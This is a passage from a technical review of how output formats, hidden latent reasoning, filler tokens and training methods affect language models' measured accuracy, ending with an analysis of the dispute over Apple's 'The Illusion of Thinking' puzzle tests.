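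"No causal effect" is too strong for the other results, though. The researchers chose the formats themselves, so their causal conclusions depend on ordinary significance tests, which can miss real differences. On questions about computer operations, GPT-4o scored 25% in prose and 33% in JSON, and the researchers counted this 8-point difference as no effect. GPT-4o also scored at least 94% in prose on three of the eight tasks, which leaves little room to detect an improvement and suggests that the questions were too easy to strain the model. When Yuan and colleagues tested smaller models, they found effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

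Fan reports much larger losses on 100 hard competition problems. The JSON prompt is 1,774 characters long and requires a statement of the problem, the known values, an approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. To test whether the prompt's length and detail caused the losses, Fan wrote a control prompt for the same analysis in prose. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

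| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt with prompts that also contained a grammar or examples, so their 3.9 points may partly reflect the longer prompts. Fan's test controlled for this, and GPT-4o-mini lost about 9 points from the extra detail and another 19 from the format.

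Most of Haiku's 36-point loss occurred because the first test stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses reached that limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, only 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly changed the model's score.

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so a format does harm when a task is near the limit of the model's ability. The losses do tend to be larger for models that score worse on other hard tasks. But Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate with the short prompt, and only Haiku became less accurate when asked for JSON. Fan attributes this to the length of their working, since Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku 665 on problems that both solved. The difference in length explains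 why Haiku ran out of tokens, but it isn't evidence that formatting and reasoning compete inside the model.

A further test varied the amount of structure. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% with the short prompt, 58.3% with a small JSON object that had one reasoning field and one answer field, and 36.3% with the detailed version. JSON's brackets and quotation marks therefore can't explain the loss. The cause could be the number of fields, their nesting or the longer instructions, which all changed together.

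The same test included a version with only an answer field. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with that version and 58.7% with a reasoning field added, which fits *CRANE*'s point about leaving room for intermediate steps. The other three models lost little or nothing with the answer-only version. Fan asked for the format but did not enforce it token by token, so those three models may have written out some steps anyway.

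The claim that detailed JSON doesn't hurt strong models is also uncertain. When Fan repeated the detailed JSON test with Sonnet, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, because Sonnet's scores with the other prompts stayed the same. Fan may be right, but a change that affected only the most demanding format would itself be a large format effect. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a set of 133 competition problems, though that difference could be due to chance.

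The three studies disagree largely because they asked models to do different things. Yuan and colleagues mainly tested a capable model with two simple fields, often on easy tasks. Lee and colleagues also used simple fields, but with smaller models, harder tasks and more questions. Fan combined hard problems with a long list of required fields. Where their conditions overlap, the results agree fairly well. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing with simple JSON fields in Lee and colleagues' tests or in Fan's, and it lost a few points with the detailed version once it had enough tokens.

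### Formats for one-word answers

A required format can change a model's answer even when the question takes no reasoning. *One-Word Census*, an earlier study, asked 44 models open questions such as "Name a tree", which they answered with "oak" 94% of the time. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated the questions but asked for the reply in a data format. The average surprisal of the answers, which is higher for rarer answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so the typical answer became roughly 16% more common. Only six models changed significantly when considered individually, and all six moved towards the most popular answers.

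*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a much larger effect on questions about which of two things caused the other. It kept the body of the prompt the same and changed only the answer format. On one set of questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 0.263 when it had to answer yes or no, and 0.988 when it had to choose between options A and B, one for each causal direction. Both formats allow only a brief final answer, so a loss of written reasoning is unlikely to explain the gap.

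The two versions aren't quite the same question. Choosing between two directions rules out the possibility that neither thing caused the other, and a model that tends to say "no" would do badly only on the yes-or-no version. Still, the model identified the direction of cause almost every time when choosing between A and B, so its low score on the yes-or-no version doesn't show that it couldn't work out the direction. Written reasoning also helped with the yes-or-no version, raising the share of "yes" answers on these questions from 11% to 79%. The same ranking of answer formats appeared in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights.

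## Language models trained to reason without writing, or to predict further ahead

A language model that does badly when asked for only the answer may never have learned to reason without writing out the steps. To test this, researchers have to train it to answer in that format. Multiplication is a convenient test because small language models can learn it easily when they write out the steps, but hardly at all when they don't.

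In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first taught GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers and 117 million weights, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that the units came first. They then kept training it while deleting the working from the training examples, a little at a time from the beginning, until only the question and answer remained. For two nine-digit numbers, the full working had been 246 tokens long.

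The table shows how often the final answer was entirely correct.

| How GPT-2 Small learned | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| With working, which it still writes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With working, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The models in the first and last rows have the same layers and emit the same kind of output, so the format can't be the reason the first one failed. Suitable weights existed, but training on answers alone didn't produce them. Even with the working available during training, the model did worse when the researchers removed tokens twice as fast or started from the end of the working.

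With eleven-digit numbers, the method could not eliminate all of the model's written steps, but the model still got over 70% right at four times the usual speed with some of them removed. On school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after the researchers gradually removed them, and 38% when trained only on answers. Varied word problems seem harder to learn this way than a single fixed procedure.

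Such failures may reflect the training method rather than a limit of the network, though. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had tried to get the same result by training a model's hidden states to imitate those of a teacher that wrote out its working. On five-digit multiplication, this raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, from 2% to 96%, but GPT-2 Small, which has 12, reached only 10%. Gradual removal later brought GPT-2 Small to 95%, so 12 layers were enough.

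### What the successful network does inside

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two networks, each with two layers and four attention heads per layer. One was trained with written reasoning steps that were gradually removed, and the other was trained on answers only. When multiplying four-digit numbers, the first got every answer right, while the second got less than 1% right.

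In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a column total,

*t*ₖ = (sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carry from column *k* − 1,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. The last digit of *t*ₖ goes into the answer and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, the middle column has four products, plus a carry that depends on every column before it.

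Probes could read these column totals far more accurately from the successful network's hidden states than from those of the network trained on answers only. Changing one input digit at a time also showed that, in that network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond to some of the input digits they depend on.

In the successful network, each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each number and stores information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the next digit of the answer. To produce the hundreds digit, for example, it uses *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, and reads the last two from the position of *b*₂. This is a clear case of the pre-caching that Wu, Morris and Levine looked for in ordinary language models.

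The network does get some help from its output. It emits the answer's units digit first and reads each digit back, so earlier digits can help it compute the next carry. A network that had to emit the leading digit first would have to compute every carry before emitting anything.

Bai and colleagues also followed the failing network through training. It learned the first two digits and the last one almost immediately and the third some time later, but it never learned the four between the third and the last. Once it had learned the other digits, nearly all of its remaining error came from those four, so training was focused on them but still made no progress. A 12-layer network also failed to learn them.

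The researchers then trained the network to produce both the answer and hidden states from which a simple linear readout could predict the running sum. With this second target, the network learned to multiply perfectly without training on any written steps. That target specified which intermediate result was worth computing, which the answer alone had apparently not done.

The paper's remark that "scaling does not help" is too strong as a general claim. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, a family of models another group trained without written working. The version with 100 million weights got 80% of four-digit products right, and the one with 2 billion got 95%. Learning from answers alone is evidently difficult, but it can mostly succeed with other models and training set-ups.

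*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how the numbers are laid out. Writing the two numbers as one line of text separates digits that belong in the same column. With the products in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and the paper reports that a network with 321 weights is enough. The arrangement of the input can therefore matter as much as the output format. But the network also applies its small rule repeatedly, which gives it a source of serial depth that an ordinary transformer lacks, and a designer chose the grid knowing how multiplication works.

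### Dots in place of working

Gradually removing the written reasoning during training leaves a model with no extra positions between question and answer. Filler tokens keep those positions without the reasoning text. According to the theorems on padding, the extra positions allow more parallel computation but add no serial depth.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) looked for a task on which filler dots would help. The input is a list of digit strings, and the network must decide whether it contains three strings whose column sums all end in 0. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first column and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. A list of twelve strings contains 220 triples, which the network can check in parallel. At each dot, it can add one pair of strings in the first layer and look for a third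 string that completes the sum in the next layer.

The networks were small four-layer transformers trained from scratch. Given six strings, they succeeded with or without dots. Given twelve strings of three digits each, the version with dots scored 100%. The version without dots scored 66%, which was close to guessing, despite training for five times as long.

To test whether the dots contributed to the computation, the researchers gave the trained network fewer dots and retrained only its last attention layer, keeping the rest frozen. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. A control network trained on an easier version of the task needed hardly any dots.

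Learning to use the dots was difficult. In the successful runs, half of the training examples contained written working instead of dots. This working listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, so no step depended on an earlier one. When every training example contained dots, accuracy on lists of fourteen strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When the written working was more natural, with each step depending on the result of the previous one, the network failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

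This makes the main comparison a little unfair, since the network with filler dots had trained on worked solutions and the network without them had trained only on answers. A second task, counting matching pairs, helps separate the effect of the filler from that of the worked solutions. The network scored 94% with filler and 79% without, and adding worked solutions to the training of the version without filler lowered its score. So the extra positions did help, but only after training that showed the network how to use them.

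Ordinary text contains little working of that kind. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better on common question sets when given filler tokens. The empty tokens given to robots didn't improve performance either.

### Hidden states in place of words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that trains a model to use latent thoughts. For a set number of steps, the model reads its own last hidden state as its next input, then returns to writing words. Training resembles gradual removal, except that latent thoughts replace the deleted steps.

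A written token commits the model to one continuation. At a fork in a maze, for example, a model has to write "left" or "right" and may have to backtrack later. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) explains that Coconut is appealing because a hidden state can in principle hold both branches, and the next pass can extend them both. The model would then do a breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time.

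The original scores, in per cent, fit this idea fairly well. ProntoQA and ProsQA are sets of logic puzzles, and ProsQA requires more searching.

| GPT-2 with | School mathematics | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and got nearly the same scores. But a good score doesn't show that the model uses its latent thoughts. The benefit could come from how training changed the weights, as it could for the robots that learned to reason and then acted just as well without reasoning.

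They therefore trained four larger models in both styles and gave each model the reasoning it had produced for a different question. If a model depends on its intermediate steps, its accuracy should fall sharply when those steps are swapped. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Written, own steps | Written, swapped | Latent, own steps | Latent, swapped |
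|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the written steps changed more than half of the answers in every model, while swapping the latent thoughts changed between 8% and 23% of answers and hardly affected accuracy. The answers in these models evidently depended little on the content of the latent thoughts.

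The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because written reasoning often includes the answer. A model given "so the answer is C" will tend to answer C, whatever the question. MMLU is also mostly a test of recall, which may not need intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the swap on ProsQA, where Coconut had gained almost 20 points and where latent thoughts are most likely to contribute to the reasoning.

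Their other claim is that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They took a set of training questions and added passages that hinted at the right answer without stating it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when a hint favoured the right answer, 13% when there was no hint and almost 0% when the hint favoured a wrong one. Its reliance on hints grew sharply after the first round of training, when latent thoughts began to replace written steps. But later rounds also gave the model more practice with the hints, and the researchers report no comparison model that kept writing its reasoning through the same rounds. The experiment shows that latent thoughts don't protect a model from shortcuts, but not whether they make the problem worse.

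### Silent chess

Kshirsagar tested latent thoughts in a chess-playing language model based on Qwen3-14B. The model first learned to write a five-part analysis of a position, followed by a move. Kshirsagar then replaced the parts one at a time, each with two latent thoughts. With two parts replaced, 48% of the model's moves were legal. With three replaced, 19% were, and Kshirsagar went back to the version with four latent thoughts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded legal and strong moves then raised that version's share of legal moves to 61%.

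The next table shows how the percentage of legal moves changed when Kshirsagar replaced the four thoughts. The trained model scored slightly lower in this run than in the main test, even with its own thoughts.

| Content of the four thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48 | 58 |
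| Random noise of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The model did as well with an average vector or random noise as with the real thoughts, but its performance collapsed with zeros. This was probably because the zeros were unlike any input it had met in training. The collapse doesn't show that the thoughts carry information, since noise carries none about the board and worked just as well.

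The latent thoughts were also nearly identical from board to board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Kshirsagar examined them with the Jacobian lens, the method that had revealed "spider" inside Claude. When applied to the model's written analysis at suitable layers, the lens could identify the next piece about 94% of the time, but it produced mostly incoherent tokens from the latent thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that the gains are in the weights.

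This is convincing for this model, but the model had little need to reason in its silent steps. It still wrote three of the five parts of its analysis after them, so it could work out a legal move in those written parts. It also played very weakly, finding the best move about 10% of the time at every stage of training, roughly as often as picking legal moves at random would. Each version came from a single training run.

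Latent steps can matter more in Switch, a mathematics model described by Kshirsagar that also feeds back hidden states. On problems that Switch had solved using a latent step, replacing the latent state with noise lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and skipping the step lowered it by 19. Latent feedback gives a model a richer channel, but whether the model learns to use it seems to depend on the task and the training.

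### A private vocabulary

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 discrete tokens with no prior meaning to a model's vocabulary and made the model emit a sequence of up to 128 of them before its answer. Constrained decoding blocked all other tokens during this sequence but did not restrict the answer.

The new tokens meant nothing to the model at first, so the researchers trained it on examples that contained a question, ordinary written reasoning, a string of new tokens and an answer. While predicting the answer, the model could attend to the question and the new tokens but not to the written reasoning, so anything useful in that reasoning had to pass through the hidden states at the new tokens. In a second phase, the model learned to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, the researchers used reinforcement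 learning to reward strings of new tokens that led to good answers.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with the model's built-in thinking mode turned off. The token counts include the answer.

| Training | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Filler tokens before the answer | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 |
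| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6% | 169 |
| New tokens | 88.0% | 173 |
| New tokens, then reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

The final version came within two points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth as many tokens. But before reinforcement learning, the new tokens did no better than gradual removal, which uses no special tokens. The researchers didn't apply reinforcement learning to gradual removal, so the final version's advantage over it may have little to do with the new tokens.

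There is better evidence that the model uses the new tokens. Shuffling them lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and cutting the string off after 32 tokens lowered it by 6. The same changes to written reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 and 11.8 points. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, scores also rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token, which is equivalent to filler, to 64. If the model had needed only the extra positions, a vocabulary of one should have worked as well.

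These models can still do some of their reasoning in words, as working in their answers. In one example, the model emitted its private tokens and then wrote that a triangle's semi-perimeter was 21 and its area 84 before giving the height as 12. On the much harder AIME problems, responses averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these came from the private vocabulary, so the model wrote more than 3,300 ordinary tokens per problem on average. It scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for the version that reasoned in words, which used 9,343 tokens.

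### When the next token teaches the wrong lesson

The extra target that Bai and colleagues used for multiplication changed what the network learned without changing its output format. Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped puzzle raises the same issue for next-token training in general. In this small version, the network has to find the path from 0 to 6.

```
      4 — 9 — 2
     /
    0 — 7 — 1 — 6
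     \
      3 — 8 — 5
```

The network receives the connections in random order, along with the start and end, and must output 0, 7, 1, 6. During training it is also given the correct path so far, so it can predict 1 and 6 simply by following the only connection onward from the last node.

To choose 7 as the first step, the network has to start at 6, find its neighbour 1, and then find 7. Finding 1 alone doesn't help it choose 7, and the shortcut already predicts 1 where it appears in the output. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for learning only the first part of this search. If it learns only the shortcut, it has to guess the arm and is right a third of the time here, or a fifth of the time with five arms.

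The puzzle becomes easy if the network lists the path backwards, as 6, 1, 7, 0, because every step then follows the only connection that leads inwards. The network is still trained to predict one token at a time and still outputs one at a time, so the failure comes from combining both with an order that puts the hardest decision first.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training by replacing it with meaningless tokens. The network then had to predict 7, 1 and 6 from the question alone. It could no longer get 1 from 7, so it had to work back from 6 to 1, which left it one step from 7. They reported this as preliminary evidence that predicting several tokens in advance can prevent the failure.

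Multi-token prediction applies a similar idea to ordinary text. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle et al., 2024) describes a model with several output stages that share all the layers below them. From each position, one stage predicts the next token, another predicts the one after that, and so on. In the puzzle, the hidden state at 0 would have to support predictions of 7, 1 and 6 together, and the stages that predict 1 and 6 would not have 7 as input.

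The method helped larger models more. A model with 13 billion weights solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a comparable model trained only to predict the next token. The extra stages can be switched off after training, so that the model emits one token at a time as usual. The gain can then come only from what the shared layers learned, as with the driving network that improved when it also learned to predict its later commands. The gain may not mean that the model plans further ahead, because predicting four tokens from every position also gives it more to learn from in each line of text.

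## How to tell a format effect from a missing capability

A low score in one output format could come from any of the five mechanisms described at the start, or the network might be unable to do the task. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. They can let a language model write out its reasoning, or give it filler tokens. They can freeze a network and train a new output layer on its hidden states, or retrain the whole network with a richer output. They can also raise the task's serial depth, for example by adding swaps to the five-ball puzzle, which lengthens the computation but leaves the answer the same size.

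The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Explanation | Restore written reasoning | Add filler tokens | New output layer on frozen hidden states | Retrain with a richer output | Raise serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The format leaves no room for intermediate results | Large gain | Little gain if each step needs the last | No gain | Some gain on short chains | Loss grows |
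| The output is too narrow to show what the network computed | Little change | No change | Recovers the missing detail | Detail soon appears in the output | Little change |
| Training on the format taught the network too little | Little gain | No gain | No gain | Large gain, even if the old output returns | Fails even on short chains |
| Following the format uses up computation | Gain, if formatting comes afterwards | Possible gain | Partial gain at most | Loss shrinks with practice | Loss grows near the network's limit |
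| The test hides a correct answer | Little gain | No gain | Recovers the answer | Gain, as the output comes to suit the grader | Little change |
| The network lacks the ability in any format | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain from the format alone | Fails in every format |

Filler tokens are the weakest of these tests. Pfau and colleagues' networks learned to use filler dots only after special training, so a model that doesn't improve when given dots may still need more parallel computation. Success after retraining proves that a network of this design can learn the task, but it doesn't prove that the original network could do it.

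A narrow output format and a faulty test would produce nearly the same results. Researchers can tell them apart by regrading the recorded outputs. A better grading program can still find an answer that lacks a closing bracket, but it can't recover information that the output doesn't contain, such as whether a car swerved for a cyclist or a pothole when the model gave only a steering angle.

### A two-by-two comparison

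Studies of language models often confuse the effect of an output format with the effect of losing written reasoning. Testing a model under four conditions is enough to separate the two effects. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Reasoning before the answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 80% | 51% |
| JSON | 78% | 50% |

Removing the reasoning lowers the score by 29 points in free text and 28 in JSON. Switching from free text to JSON lowers it by 2 points with reasoning and 1 without. Someone who compared only two of the conditions, free text with reasoning and JSON without reasoning, would find a 30-point loss and might blame JSON for all of it. With 500 questions per condition, the margin of error on each difference would be about 5 points, so JSON might have no effect.

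If JSON with reasoning had scored 60%, the format would have lowered the score by 20 points with reasoning and still by only 1 without. That would suggest that JSON interferes with the reasoning, perhaps by shortening it, as Lee and colleagues often found. Researchers therefore need to record how much reasoning the model writes in each format. They also need to put the reasoning field before the answer, use the same grader throughout and set a token limit that no response reaches.

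### What a probe can establish

Training a new output layer on frozen hidden states is the same as training a probe, so the new layer may likewise learn to solve the task itself. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe trained to label parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model had computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

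In a *control task*, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels and calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

We would learn little about the model from a probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

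Selectivity can also mislead. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) appeared highly selective in one test but scored 74% on random labels in another, only about 20 points below its score on the real labels. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain the random labels. A hidden state that identifies a word, for instance, also determines that word's random label.

A control task therefore has to test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning would help a model recover the correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might succeed just by using a state's position. For one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states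 from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. When Li and colleagues gave the driving system VAD a false speed, it still detected other cars, but its path mostly followed the speed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in models that can answer questions about other people's beliefs but don't act on them. Such a model might lack the ability, have it but not use it without a prompt, or represent the beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. The survey suggests changing the represented beliefs while a model plays Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must consider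 what the others know. If the model's moves changed to match, those representations would be guiding its play.

A failed probe is also weak evidence of a missing capability. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a linear probe has to tell whether they differ. No weighted sum of the two is high whenever they differ and low whenever they match, so the probe must fail, though a later layer could easily compare them. Researchers might also probe the wrong layer or token. The multiplication network of Bai and colleagues stored partial products at the positions of other digits, so a probe trained only on the last token could miss them. A failure is stronger evidence if several kinds of probe fail at every layer, and if the same probes succeed on a network known to have the information.

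### Performance and competence

Linguists and psychologists have a similar problem when they test people. Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, roughly what someone can do under good conditions, from *performance*, what they actually do. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the example of blocking someone's view of a page, which stops them from reading it but doesn't show that they can't read. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between humans and machines. According to the summary in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that a difference in scores may come from how testers present the task rather than from a difference in ability.

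Capability, as used so far, is close to competence. A tester can easily abuse this idea by blaming any failure on the test conditions. To show that a network has a capability, researchers need to find at least one condition in which the same weights succeed.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of language. A tester can ask the model which of two sentences is grammatical, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. A model might give "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here" and still choose the wrong one when asked. The models generally did worse when answering questions than when their probabilities were compared directly. The two methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu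 and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to such a question can't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Outsiders can't always compare probabilities, because many companies restrict access to them.

Hu and Frank (2024) argue in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that the extra demands of a test, such as understanding an unfamiliar question format, can hide an ability that the test is supposed to measure.

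The way testers prompt more recent models still affects the results. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash do long multiplication by treating the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash did better with this prompt than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that GPT-5.2 failed certain moves in a puzzle when it had to begin its response with them, but could make them after starting from an easier position. Both changes also affected the reasoning the models wrote, so the results are evidence about capability but don't isolate the effect of format.

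### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public dispute in 2025 involved nearly all of these problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, on four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. It moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
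- In Checker Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue checkers swap places.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move. The models had to output the complete list of moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

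Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. But the accuracy of all the reasoning models fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and in the Tower of Hanoi the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Adding a solution algorithm to the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general reasoning abilities that hold up beyond a certain complexity.

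*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes the models' failures to the tests. It estimates about 10 tokens per move, so a solution for 12 disks would need about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. In one transcript from another user's rerun, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved.

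The objection to River Crossing was correct, and the current version of the Apple paper omits those sizes, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. But the models had already begun to fail River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The output limit also can't explain the collapse on Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, since the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came after about 40 or 50 moves, and a correct list that was cut short would contain no wrong moves.

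Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models knew the method. But asking for a program changes the task as well as the format. The program is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it doesn't require keeping track of the disks through 32,767 moves.

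The Apple researchers also overstated what one of their tests showed. They wrote that with an algorithm in the prompt, the models only had to carry out prescribed steps. That is true for the Tower of Hanoi, but the Checker Jumping algorithm involves trying moves and backtracking when they fail, so the model still has to search for the solution.

### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, which is further evidence that the output limit is not the main cause of failure.

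The same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so solving the puzzle for 100 pairs only requires repeating these two moves. The model could evidently output a long list of correct moves when the pattern was simple.

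Raju and Netrapalli gave three models a rule for choosing which disk to move next in the Tower of Hanoi. They also labelled the disks in random order so that the models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli argue that small errors in attention add up until they are large enough to change a token. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of a perfect answer to a task of length *c* is

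1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. The model would seem to collapse even though nothing about its method had changed. The general formula fitted results from eight tasks well, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. But the researchers didn't look inside the models, and other errors that build up gradually could produce a similar curve.

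Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a special reasoning mode. Each call gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. Their software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

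1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

If *p* is 0.999 and errors are independent, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves. The software also discarded long or badly formatted responses because they were more often wrong. A grader that repairs bad formatting may therefore credit a model for an answer it reached by luck or confusion.

This result shows that even a small model can make the individual moves reliably. It doesn't refute the Apple paper's claims about planning, because the prompt contained the strategy and outside software carried the position from one move to the next. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open-source models failed completely with six or more disks, and concluded that current models lack the means to keep track of a puzzle's state and backtrack. That conclusion is too strong if the same kind of model can succeed when software stores the state for it.

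Asking for one move at a time isn't always enough, though. In Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, even with the strategy in the prompt. Voting can't correct these errors, because the wrong answer usually wins. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the errors.

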